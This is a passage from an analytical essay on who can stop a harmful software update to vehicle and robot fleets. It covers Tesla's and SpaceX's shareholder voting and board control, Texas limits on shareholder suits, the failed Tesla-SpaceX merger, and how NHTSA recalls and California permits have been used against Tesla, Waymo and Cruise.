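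A new voting scheme may strengthen the board further. On 29 September 2026 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, cleared Tesla to let small investors sign a standing instruction that votes their shares as the board recommends. Lambert (2026) described the terms in *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*. Investors can apply the instruction to all votes, or exclude contested director elections and major deals such as mergers. They can override any vote or leave the scheme free of charge, and are reminded of it at least once a year. They can't give a standing instruction to vote against the board or to follow anyone else's advice. Tesla casts the votes as soon as it files its final proxy statement, which sets out the ballot, and before shareholders receive that document.

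ExxonMobil had a similar retail voting program first. Sidley's *SEC grants no action relief for retail voting program* (2025) described the September 2025 letter in which SEC staff first said they would not recommend enforcement against a company for running one.

Small investors hold about 30% of Tesla's shares. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of those shares joined the scheme. The board could then count on 6% of all votes. A founder who held 20% and agreed with the board would bring the bloc to 26%, and opponents would need about 68% of the remaining shares to outvote it, even with full turnout. The scheme primarily protects the board, since the same 6% would count against Musk if the directors opposed him.

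Its defenders have a fair point about turnout, since many small investors never vote. Letting these investors choose among several standing instructions, including one to vote against the board, would also raise turnout, without giving directors a reserve of votes.

### Taking directors to court

Shareholders who lose a vote can sometimes sue. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Suits over failed oversight are called Caremark claims, after a health-care company whose case reached a Delaware court in 1996. Delaware judges now hold directors liable if they made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. A bad decision isn't enough, and judges dismiss most of these claims early.

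In September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed shareholders' oversight claim against Boeing's directors to proceed. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly and had no procedure requiring managers to report safety problems to it. They also alleged that after the first crash, directors treated the matter largely as a publicity problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety.

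A robot or car maker could face a similar suit if its directors never asked how the company approves updates, or if they heard of repeated failures and did nothing. Tesla's annual report amendment lists four board committees, for audit, pay, governance and disclosure controls. None has product safety in its name, although one may cover it. Denholm's remarks about "evil" uses of technology would make it hard for Tesla's directors to argue that misuse was outside their responsibility.

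But directors who study a dangerous behaviour policy and approve it in good faith would probably escape liability. A suit also comes far too late to stop an update. Boeing's directors settled more than two and a half years after the second crash, whereas aviation authorities grounded the aircraft within days.

Texas has made such suits harder to bring. A 2025 law lets listed companies require that shareholders, alone or as a group, hold a minimum stake of up to 3% before bringing a derivative suit, and Tesla adopted the full 3% that May. That stake is about 113 million shares on the January 2026 share count, and was worth about $42 billion at Tesla's October 2025 market value of roughly $1.4 trillion. Musk qualifies, as do a few large fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, which rarely sue the companies they invest in. Tesla's November 2025 ballot included a proposal to repeal the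 threshold, according to Boardroom Alpha's meetings calendar.

DiNapoli and a Colorado pension fund for police and firefighters were lead plaintiffs in the Boeing case. Neither fund owned close to 3% of Boeing. Under Tesla's rule, they would have needed far larger shareholders to join them before they could file the claim.

The same Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith. To overcome the presumption, a shareholder has to prove something like fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing breach of the law. Ignoring warnings on purpose might meet that standard, but merely failing to set up a reporting system might not. Texas courts have decided few cases of this kind. Shareholders can still sue under federal securities law if a company misleads them, but such a suit would be about what Tesla told investors about its fleet, not how it ran the fleet.

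Texas also lets companies restrict shareholder proposals. Under the federal rule, an investor can submit one with between $2,000 and $25,000 of stock, depending on how long they have held it. A Texas company that opts into the state's stricter rule can require $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes, held for at least six months. It can also require the proposer to seek support from holders of at least 67% of the voting power, which means running a national campaign. *Amend Article X of the Bylaws at Tesla Motors*, a proposal on the website of PRI, a United Nations-backed investor network, would invalidate certain bylaw changes under Texas law unless holders of two-thirds of the votes ratified them within a year.

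### Is a founder's stake a safeguard?

Musk's argument has some force. If robots become numerous and capable, people with no interest in making cars will place a high value on controlling the company that updates them. A buyer could try to assemble a majority from scattered shareholders, many of whom would sell for a good price. A founder with a quarter of the votes makes that much harder, and gives customers and regulators one person to hold responsible. Without such a founder, much of the voting power would lie with index fund managers and the advisers they follow, whom nobody chose for their judgement about robots. Musk also asked for a stake that others could outvote, which is much less control than some founders have.

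The argument's weakness is that it assumes the founder is the one to trust. Opponents need the same 66.7% to remove a founder whether he has misused the fleet or merely disappointed investors. The founder can also sell his shares, pledge them for a loan or leave them to heirs, so a stake that reassures people today may belong to someone else in ten years. Before shareholders approved Musk's award, Denholm told them that Musk might leave if they refused it. A founder who can win votes by threatening to leave can presumably win other things the same way.

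The staggered board already protects Musk from a sudden ousting, because even a buyer with a majority of the shares would normally have to wait until the 2028 meeting to control the board. Extra votes give him fairly little added protection against such a buyer, but more against shareholders who still want him gone after considering it for two years.

The board would need a standing rule to stop a harmful update on the day someone orders it, because neither the stake nor the elections would help that quickly. Such a rule could require two directors without ties to the chief executive to approve any order to disable large numbers of machines, with an exception for urgent safety stops. Directors could adopt it at their next meeting without a shareholder vote. It would bind Musk and any successor, which should appeal to him because he worries about losing control of the robots to someone he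 doesn't know. A later board could repeal the rule just as easily, unless shareholders wrote it into the charter.

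## What changes when one person controls the votes?

Requiring two directors to approve any mass disablement protects a fleet only if the chief executive can't replace them. Musk can't replace Tesla's directors alone, because he has only about a fifth of the votes, but he can replace directors at SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company he also runs. SpaceX runs Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine's army relies on, but it doesn't make cars or humanoid robots. Until 7 December 2026, the two companies were negotiating a merger that could have brought Tesla's cars and robots under SpaceX's voting rules.

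### Half the votes for an eleventh of the shares

In a company with dual-class shares, founders usually keep the class with more votes and sell the other to the public. Suppose that a founder owns a fraction *x* of all the shares, that each of them carries *k* votes, and that everyone else's shares carry one. The founder's part of the votes is

*kx* / (*kx* + 1 − *x*),

which reaches one half when *x* = 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes per share, that is one eleventh, or about 9.1% of the company. A founder with 20% of the shares would have 71% of the votes.

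The founder's financial risk doesn't grow with the votes. If a reckless update wipes $11 billion off the company's value, a founder with one eleventh of the shares loses $1 billion and the other shareholders lose $10 billion, although they could not have stopped the update.

Nasdaq, the exchange that lists Tesla and SpaceX, treats a company as "controlled" if one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, and it does not have to leave nominations and executive pay to committees composed only of them. SpaceX told investors it intended to use some of these exemptions.

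### How Musk keeps control of SpaceX

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus, describes two classes of stock. The Class A shares offered to the public carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten.

Published figures for Musk's share of the votes range from 82% to 88%. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) gave his share before the offering as 85.1%. The preliminary prospectus gave 82.4% afterwards, or 82.3% if the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares. orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026) reports the same two figures from the final prospectus, filed on 12 June. The two are so close that about 82% is the figure to use. A letter from investors gives 88.4%, which is hard to explain, since selling new one-vote shares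 to other people should have lowered his percentage.

Musk holds most of SpaceX's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and a majority of all votes. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up to a whole number. Musk therefore chooses those directors, and his overall majority lets him choose the rest. Under the charter, only a vote of Class B holders can remove him as a director, chair or chief executive, so even a unanimous SpaceX board could not dismiss him, whereas Tesla's board could.

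Class B shareholders can elect 51% of the board as long as a single Class B share exists. A Class B share generally becomes an ordinary Class A share when its owner sells it, so Musk could sell most of his stake and still choose most directors, provided he kept more Class B shares than everyone else combined. By my calculation from the prospectus, other people appear to hold around 500 million Class B shares, or about 4% of the company. Musk could therefore keep control of the board with little more than 4% of the stock, less than half of the one eleventh (about 9%) he would need if he relied only on Class B's ten votes per share.

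If Musk sold more than that, control of the board would pass to the other Class B holders. SpaceX warns investors of this possibility. He has agreed not to sell until June 2027, and after that he has no obligation to keep any shares.

Shareholders would find it harder to sue SpaceX than most companies. SpaceX has adopted the same Texas ownership thresholds as Tesla for lawsuits on the company's behalf, and 3% of its stock was worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Its bylaws require nearly every shareholder dispute to go to the Texas Business Court. If a shareholder files in another court and that court refuses, in a final judgment, to transfer the case, the dispute goes to binding private arbitration. Shareholders also give up jury trials and class actions. SpaceX concedes that the added costs could exceed what a shareholder with a small claim might recover. It also calls its legal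 position on some federal securities claims "untested", because federal law reserves those claims for federal courts.

### The investors' letter and the case for a time limit

Three days before SpaceX filed its final prospectus, the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, asked Musk and his board for a single class of shares with one vote each. If SpaceX refused, the council wanted the extra votes to end within seven years unless each class of shareholders voted to extend them (*Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, 2026). The council also objected to the limits on lawsuits and shareholder proposals, and to charter terms that leave Musk free to compete with SpaceX. The signers included DiNapoli and the head of the Colorado police and firefighters' fund, whose institutions had led the case against Boeing's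 directors.

For a fleet, the council's most useful request was probably for two-thirds of the directors to be independent and, if Musk remained chair, for a lead independent director with a say over the board's agenda and the information it receives. That say matters because directors can't object to an update they don't know about.

SpaceX kept both classes of shares. The company had already argued in its prospectus that Musk's large stake gives him a financial reason to help it succeed, and it maintained that its bylaws were lawful. It also acknowledged that the structure would "limit or preclude" other shareholders' influence.

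Research gives some support to time limits on extra votes. Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, reported in his 2018 speech *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* that seven or more years after going public, companies with permanent extra votes traded at a significant discount to companies whose extra votes had an end date. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018) that dual-class companies tend to start out with higher valuations than similar single-class companies, but that this advantage fades within about a decade. This fits the idea that a founder's vision is worth most in the early years.

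Neither comparison proves that time limits cause the difference, because founders who accept a limit may run their companies differently anyway. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon argued in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019) that the evidence doesn't justify any particular number of years, and preferred limits tied to events, such as the founder leaving the company. All of this research is about investors' returns, and a discount in the share price doesn't show whether a company sends out more dangerous updates.

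A seven-year limit would change less at SpaceX than the council suggests in its letter. In *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts Musk's ownership at about 45% of the shares. If he still held that much in 2033, every share carried one vote, and all shareholders voted, opponents would need about 91% of the other votes to defeat him. If holders of fewer than about 82% of the other shares voted, they could not defeat him even if they all opposed him. The limit would matter most if he had sold much of his stake by then, because without the limit he could keep control with very little money at risk.

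### The merger that failed

On an earnings call on 20 October 2026, Musk said that combining Tesla and SpaceX was "a good idea" and that each board had set up a special committee to examine it. A special committee is a small group of directors who negotiate in place of the full board when some members have a conflict of interest. Denholm led Tesla's committee, according to EconoTimes.

Both companies kept Musk off their committees. He owned about 45% of SpaceX but only a fifth of Tesla, so a low price for Tesla in the deal would have favoured him.

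Under the plan, Tesla's shareholders would have received SpaceX shares in place of their own. It needed approval from the holders of more than half of all Tesla shares, which Musk called "quite a high hurdle". If his own fifth counted in favour, he needed another 30%, or three in eight of the shares he didn't own. If turnout among those shares had been 69%, about the same as in November 2025, he would have needed 54% of the votes cast by other shareholders. At SpaceX, he could have passed an ordinary shareholder vote alone.

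If SpaceX had bought Tesla with new Class A shares at early December market values, Musk's share of SpaceX's votes would probably have fallen from about 82% to about 73%. 胡 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会上，马斯克只字未提与SpaceX合并事宜*, put those values at $1.68 trillion for Tesla and $1.88 trillion for SpaceX. SpaceX had roughly 13.1 billion shares after its offering, so it would have had to issue about 11.7 billion more. Tesla's other shareholders, who have about four-fifths of Tesla's votes, would have had about 12% of the votes in the merged company. If SpaceX had paid 20% above the market price, Musk would still have had about 71%.

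As Tesla's only shareholder, SpaceX would have chosen all of its directors, so their staggered terms and the votes of index funds would no longer have mattered. The people at Tesla who build and sign updates might have noticed no change on the first day. Today, if Musk ordered a change to the behaviour policy that Tesla's executives thought dangerous, they could take their objection to a board with the power to dismiss him. After the merger, they could have taken it only to directors he had chosen, who could not remove him from the top of the parent company.

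That outcome depended on terms the companies never settled. SpaceX could have agreed to give up the ten-vote shares or the right to elect 51% of the board, or to let Tesla keep a separate board with its own powers. The committees could have required separate approval by a majority of shareholders other than Musk. The companies would also have had to decide what would happen to the Tesla shares that Musk can still earn under his 2025 pay award.

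At Tesla's meeting on 3 December, Denholm reported progress but no agreement, and Musk did not mention the merger in his speech. Four days later the companies ended the talks. SpaceX told regulators that they could not agree on "price and other terms", according to ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026). *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that investors and advisers expected Tesla's shareholders to want a premium of around 20%. Tesla's shares fell by more than 11% that morning. Both companies have dissolved their committees but remain free to try again.

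Quiroz-Gutierrez sees the collapse as a sign that Musk's power over his companies has limits, and it does, at least for mergers. The directors on SpaceX's committee let a deal fail that Musk had publicly favoured, even though he could have voted them off the board. But refusing to overpay for Tesla also protected his larger stake in SpaceX, so they may not have been defying him. The committees existed only because Musk had a conflict of interest. An order to change how a million cars drive would normally create no such conflict, and shareholders would not vote on it.

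### Who can remove whom elsewhere

Other companies that run or build fleets range from one share, one vote to nearly as much concentration as SpaceX.

| Company | Largest individual holders and their votes | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Musk, about 20% | The board |
| SpaceX | Musk, about 82% | Class B holders, and so Musk himself |
| Alphabet (Waymo) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, just over half together | The board, which the two founders can replace if they agree |
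| Amazon (Zoox) | Jeff Bezos, under 10% | The board, which shareholders elect every year |
| XPeng | He Xiaopeng, nearly 70% | The board, most of which He can replace |
| BYD | Wang Chuanfu, about 17% | The board |

Alphabet's founders also have ten-vote shares, with no time limit. Neither has a majority of the votes alone, and neither has held an executive post at the company since 2019. To force a change at Waymo, they would have to agree with each other, replace Alphabet's directors or persuade them to act, and have those directors change Waymo's management. Each step involves someone who could object or leak the plan. If the founders disagreed, other shareholders' votes would decide the outcome.

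A parent company with no controlling shareholder can still run a subsidiary as strictly as a founder would. Amazon, which owns the robotaxi company Zoox, has one class of shares, and shareholders could outvote Bezos, its founder and chair, at any annual meeting. But Zoox has no outside shareholders, so Amazon's management can replace Zoox's at any time.

The two Chinese companies differ as much as the American ones do. BYD, one of the world's largest makers of electric cars, gives every share one vote, so Wang, its founder and chief executive, needs other shareholders' support. XPeng makes electric cars and is developing robotaxis and humanoid robots. Its founder and chief executive, He Xiaopeng, owns just under a fifth of the shares but holds a majority of the votes, almost exactly the proportion given by the formula for ten-vote shares.

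XPeng is also listed in Hong Kong, where the stock exchange restricts extra votes more than Nasdaq does. The extra votes end if the founder dies, leaves the board or transfers the shares. On some decisions, including the election and removal of independent directors, each share carries only one vote. XPeng's founder, He Xiaopeng, can therefore lose a vote on these directors, which Musk can't at SpaceX. The independent directors are a minority of the board and couldn't stop an update alone, but he can't dismiss them for asking about it.

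### One person in charge

Concentrated control has advantages for a fleet. When a bad update injures people, a controlling founder can't plausibly blame the board or the shareholders, and regulators know whom to question. A founder can also order an emergency stop, or keep unprofitable robotaxis in their depots for months, without fear of being fired over a poor quarter.

Ten-vote shares also protect a company from hostile buyers better than Tesla's arrangements do. A hostile buyer could try to acquire a majority of Tesla's shares and then wait out the staggered board, but one who bought every SpaceX Class A share that Musk doesn't own would still lose every vote. Buying Musk's Class B shares wouldn't secure their extra votes either, because they generally become ordinary shares when sold. If large fleets of household robots ever exist, it will matter that a criminal group or a hostile government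 can't buy the votes on the stock market.

An attacker that doesn't hold the votes could still threaten, blackmail or deceive the person who does. Threshold signing is meant to remove the risk of a single compromised keyholder, but a founder who can replace every director, and through them every executive and keyholder, brings that risk back. The founder may be more careful than the average keyholder, but nobody inside the company can remove a careless founder.

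The claim about responsibility is also incomplete, because knowing whom to blame helps only if someone can act on it. SpaceX's other shareholders can't vote Musk out, and few could sue him. Regulators, prosecutors and injured customers can still act, but usually only after the harm has occurred.

Succession is a further problem. SpaceX describes itself as highly dependent on Musk and says replacing him could be a long and uncertain process. Its charter lets shares keep their ten votes after some transfers within a family, so his heirs could inherit control of the company even if no one had judged them fit to run it. Hong Kong's rule would end the extra votes at his death.

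A company could keep most of its protection against hostile buyers without giving one person the final say over mass disablements. Its charter could require approval from two directors elected by ordinary shareholders other than the founder. A hostile buyer who won those two seats could block a mass disablement but not order one. At SpaceX, this change would need Musk's support because no charter amendment can pass without his votes.

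## What can regulators force after release?

If a carmaker's founder controlled the votes as Musk does at SpaceX, nobody inside the company could overrule him on a dangerous update, so outsiders would have to. On American roads, the outsider with the broadest authority is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency. Its main power is to make a manufacturer recall cars that turn out to be unsafe after release. Unlike some foreign regulators, it doesn't approve a car's software beforehand.

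### How a recall works

Federal law requires a recall when a vehicle violates a federal safety standard or has a safety defect. The standards are specific. In early 2024, for example, Tesla recalled nearly 2.2 million cars because the lettering on some warning lights was too small. "Safety defect" is much vaguer. The 1966 statute protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, but doesn't define how much risk is unreasonable. Federal appeals judges held in the 1970s that the government must usually show more than a trivial number of failures, but need not wait for injuries.

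The manufacturer normally decides first whether a defect affects safety. Once it concludes that one does, it has five working days to send NHTSA a report on the cars, the defect and the planned fix. It then has 60 days to write to owners. It must repair the cars for free, replace them, or refund the price less depreciation, but it no longer has to do this for free once a car is more than 15 years old. Dealers can't sell a new car with an open recall, but federal law doesn't require private owners to accept the repair.

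If the manufacturer does nothing, NHTSA can open an investigation, demand documents and ask for a recall. If the company refuses, the agency can publish an initial decision, hear the company's response and then order the recall. The company can still refuse, and the government then has to prove the defect to a federal judge, who weighs the evidence afresh. The government sued General Motors in 1983 over 1.1 million cars whose rear brakes allegedly locked too easily. It lost at trial in 1987 and on appeal the next year.

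That gives NHTSA a reason to bargain. Manufacturers have reasons too, including the risk of bad publicity and fines that could reach about $139 million for a related series of violations at 2025 rates. In early 2023 NHTSA asked Tesla to recall about 363,000 cars because Full Self-Driving could, among other faults, drive straight ahead from a turn-only lane. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but recalled the cars.

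Even when NHTSA forces a recall, the manufacturer designs the remedy. If the remedy is software, the manufacturer also signs and sends it. NHTSA can call a remedy inadequate and press for another, but it has no signing keys and can't install code on vehicles itself.

### When an update counts as a recall

Manufacturers can carry out some recalls by sending software, without a trip to a workshop. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, calls these "virtual recalls" in *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, and has distinguished them from "physical recalls" since 2012. An update is a recall, however it is delivered, if it corrects an unreasonable safety risk, but not if it adds a feature or makes a reasonably safe system safer.

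In 2018, Tesla released an update to the Model 3's brakes without a recall. That was lawful only if the brakes were already reasonably safe. As Smith points out, people often dispute what counts as reasonably safe, and remote updates will give them more occasions to do so.

The manufacturer is the first to decide whether an update is a repair or an improvement, and it has an incentive to call a repair an improvement. In September 2021, while NHTSA was investigating Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles, Tesla sent out an update that helped its cars detect flashing emergency lights at night. It did not file a recall. The next month, NHTSA wrote to ask why and reminded the company that an update correcting an unreasonable safety risk requires a recall notice.

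In February 2023, Musk wrote that calling a remote software update a recall was "anachronistic and just flat wrong". The word can sound wrong, because it covers both small lettering on a warning light and airbags that spray metal at the driver, and because an owner may get a recall letter weeks after the car has received its fix. Smith agrees that the letters are out of date and that journalists should say early on which kind of recall they mean, but he argues that an easy fix doesn't make the original danger less serious.

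The recall process also leaves a public record. The manufacturer has to state what the fault was, which cars had it and how it was addressed, and then report for several quarters on how many cars have the fix. With an ordinary update, the company can write "minor improvements" in the release notes, and nobody outside the company can check whether the update worked.

Virtual recalls reach nearly every car, while federal estimates from the 2010s put completion of ordinary car recalls at roughly 65% to 75%. Tesla's December 2023 recall of its Autopilot driver-assistance system had reached 1,821,966 of 2,031,220 cars, or 89.7%, by the end of March 2024, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). By the end of 2025 the figure was 98.8%. A smaller Tesla recall in December 2023, over doors that could unlock in a crash, reached 99.4% of its 120,423 cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall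 Quarterly Report 23V862* (2026).

At the end of 2025, 23,728 cars in the Autopilot recall still lacked the fix. A 70% completion rate would have left about 609,000 without it. The unfixed cars are still more than five times the size of Waymo's fleet, and their number is falling slowly. Tesla fixed fewer than 2,000 in the final quarter of 2025.

### Removing the rolling stop

In October 2020 Tesla began giving a group of drivers a test version of Full Self-Driving that could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The car did this only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, had a clear enough view, and was at an intersection where every road had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. State traffic laws require a full stop.

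NHTSA officials met with Tesla twice in January 2022, and on 20 January the company agreed to recall 53,822 cars. The remedy was an over-the-air update that disabled the rolling-stop function. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function, and Musk wrote that "there were no safety issues".

In this case a regulator got a behaviour policy removed from a fleet within weeks, before anyone had reported harm and despite the chief executive's public disagreement. But by then the cars had been rolling through stop signs for 15 months. The policy was also unusually easy to identify because Tesla had written it as a rule with a speed threshold and a list of conditions, so NHTSA could object to that rule and Tesla could turn it off.

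Regulators will find learned behaviour harder to remove. On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) puts the number of cars at about 1,000 and lists three video links as the supporting evidence. NHTSA has yet to decide whether to investigate. The law gives it 120 days after a petition is filed, although it often takes longer. If it finds a pattern, Tesla might have to retrain the system or put a hard limit on top of it, and NHTSA would have to judge the result by how the cars then drive.

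### Two million cars and a disputed remedy

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, while the driver is supposed to watch the road. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles, and eventually reviewed 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Thirteen of those 211 crashes were fatal.

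The agency's main concern was drivers who had stopped paying attention. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes for which it had enough data, an attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate in so many places.

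Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023, eight weeks after NHTSA began presenting its concerns to the company and 28 months after the investigation opened. The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out:

- an optional setting that lets drivers start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, so that steering by accident turns off the cruise control as well as the automatic steering
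- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y

Through the suspension, the recall gave Tesla's software a new way to lock owners out of a function, although people usually think of a recall as a limit on the manufacturer.

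NHTSA soon doubted that the remedy worked, and on 25 April 2024 it opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the problem. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. When the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began between updated and older cars. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could switch it on or off, even while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks after the recall. It had sent out separate updates, outside the recall, to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, two problems NHTSA had raised with it earlier.

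The 20 crashes don't prove that the remedy failed. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types in roughly the last year of pre-recall crashes it analysed, or about 17 a month. The 20 after the recall happened over four and a half months, or fewer than five a month. But the second count was preliminary, covered only cars with the update, and may have missed crashes that Tesla had yet to report. To compare the two periods properly, NHTSA needs to know how far the cars drove on Autopilot with and without the remedy. In its letter, it asked for those mileages week by week, which only Tesla has.

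More than two and a half years later, NHTSA does not appear to have published a decision closing the inquiry. Tesla has meanwhile installed the disputed update in 98.8% of the cars. That figure presumably includes cars whose drivers have never turned on the single-pull setting, so it is a poor measure of how much safer the fleet has become.

Another Tesla investigation did end with NHTSA satisfied. Basenor's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Power Steering Probe After OTA Fix* (2026), from a company that sells Tesla accessories, reports that the agency opened an investigation in July 2023 into steering failures in about 376,000 cars and closed it in June 2026, after an OTA recall and a drop in complaints. A steering fix is also easier to judge than a fix for driver inattention, because drivers notice a loss of power steering and complain about it, but seldom report their own inattention.

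### Waymo and the school buses

In October 2025, NHTSA began looking at how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, after a video from Atlanta showed one of the cars driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more.

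The Austin district could issue $300 tickets, for a total of $5,700 if it had ticketed every violation. It also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo declined, and the district had no power to compel it.

Waymo filed a recall of more than 3,000 cars on 10 December 2025, but it had already finished updating them on 17 November. So NHTSA didn't need the recall to get the software changed. The recall was useful because in it Waymo told NHTSA what the fault was and that it had been fixed, and NHTSA could hold the company to those statements.

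On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing its software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

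Both statements could be true. Waymo may have sent further updates over the winter that worked better than the first. The first fix may also have had some effect even though most incidents came after it, since the service was growing and school districts had started to watch for violations. NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, so outsiders can't work out a rate. The agency took almost a year after the fix to open a formal inquiry into whether it had worked.

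### Six days in California

Some states also require permits for driverless cars. In California, a company needs a permit from the DMV to run cars without a driver, and another from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. The DMV can suspend or restrict the permit it issued without waiting for NHTSA to find a defect.

Waymo's cars were having problems on freeways well before the DMV's ban. In April and May 2026, they drove past ramp closures and into construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, and in June the company recalled nearly 3,900 of them, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo suspended freeway trips in May and resumed them later in the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three cars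 entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame.

The DMV restricted the permit on 11 November and announced the restriction six days later. Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and it could test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To get its driverless cars back on freeways, Waymo has to show that they can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV has set no date for a decision.

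Waymo's nationwide withdrawal from freeways affected the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company filed its two fleet-wide recalls on 19 November.

One recall concerned hand signals from police and other emergency workers. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, lost sight of the officer behind an obstruction, and then had a collision. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Only the closed-lane recall lacks a finished remedy. Rivers reported that Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways until it trusts them around closed lanes.

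Smith anticipated in 2014 that a manufacturer able to change its cars remotely would have to decide very quickly whether to disable a faulty function, restrict it, or leave it on until a fix is ready, and how long to test the fix. After the June recall, Waymo restored freeway trips and the problem came back. Outside California, Waymo again decides whether to restore them.

California had used its permit power more severely three years earlier. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It found the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting information about their safety.

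DMV officials said Cruise hadn't shown them the dragging at their first meeting and that they learned of it from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that Cruise employees had played the video without pointing out the dragging, and that internet trouble probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless service across the country, and in early November it recalled 950 cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

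| | California permit | Federal recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cars covered | Driverless cars under the permit, in California | Every affected car in the country, whoever owns it |
| If the company disagrees | It must persuade the DMV that its cars are safe | NHTSA must prove a safety defect in court |
| Waymo, after the incident of 5 November 2026 | Freeway ban in 6 days | Filing in 14 days, with one remedy unfinished |
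| Cruise, after the crash of 2 October 2023 | Suspension in 22 days | Filing in about 5 weeks |

The permit is faster mainly because the company has to satisfy the DMV that its cars are safe enough, or lose the permit. For cars already sold, NHTSA has to build a case, and the manufacturer can leave them on the road in the meantime. In 2014 the Obama administration asked Congress to let NHTSA act at once against imminent hazards, but Congress did not agree.

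Both companies went further than California required and stopped their cars nationwide. Their cars in other states ran much the same software, and a company that kept operating them after a regulator had called them dangerous would have struggled to explain another crash to a jury. But these are only two cases, and both companies were seeking permission to expand. A company that cared less about regulators' goodwill might have stopped only where it had to.

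The permit also doesn't cover the largest fleets. A car whose driver must supervise it doesn't need a driverless permit, so the DMV could not have used one to take Autopilot off California's roads.

### What a recall can't reach

NHTSA usually acts after crashes, complaints or videos reveal a problem. The rolling stop is a partial exception because the agency acted on the risk alone, though still after the release. An update that makes every car in a fleet dangerous on the day it arrives could cause harm before NHTSA opens an investigation.

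The agency also depends on companies to tell it about crashes. Since 2021 it has required them to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, and it learned of most of the 20 crashes in the Autopilot inquiry this way. But companies don't always know about their own crashes. Tesla mostly receives crash data when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021, according to NHTSA. The reporting rule is an agency order, so NHTSA can weaken it without asking Congress, as it did in 2025.

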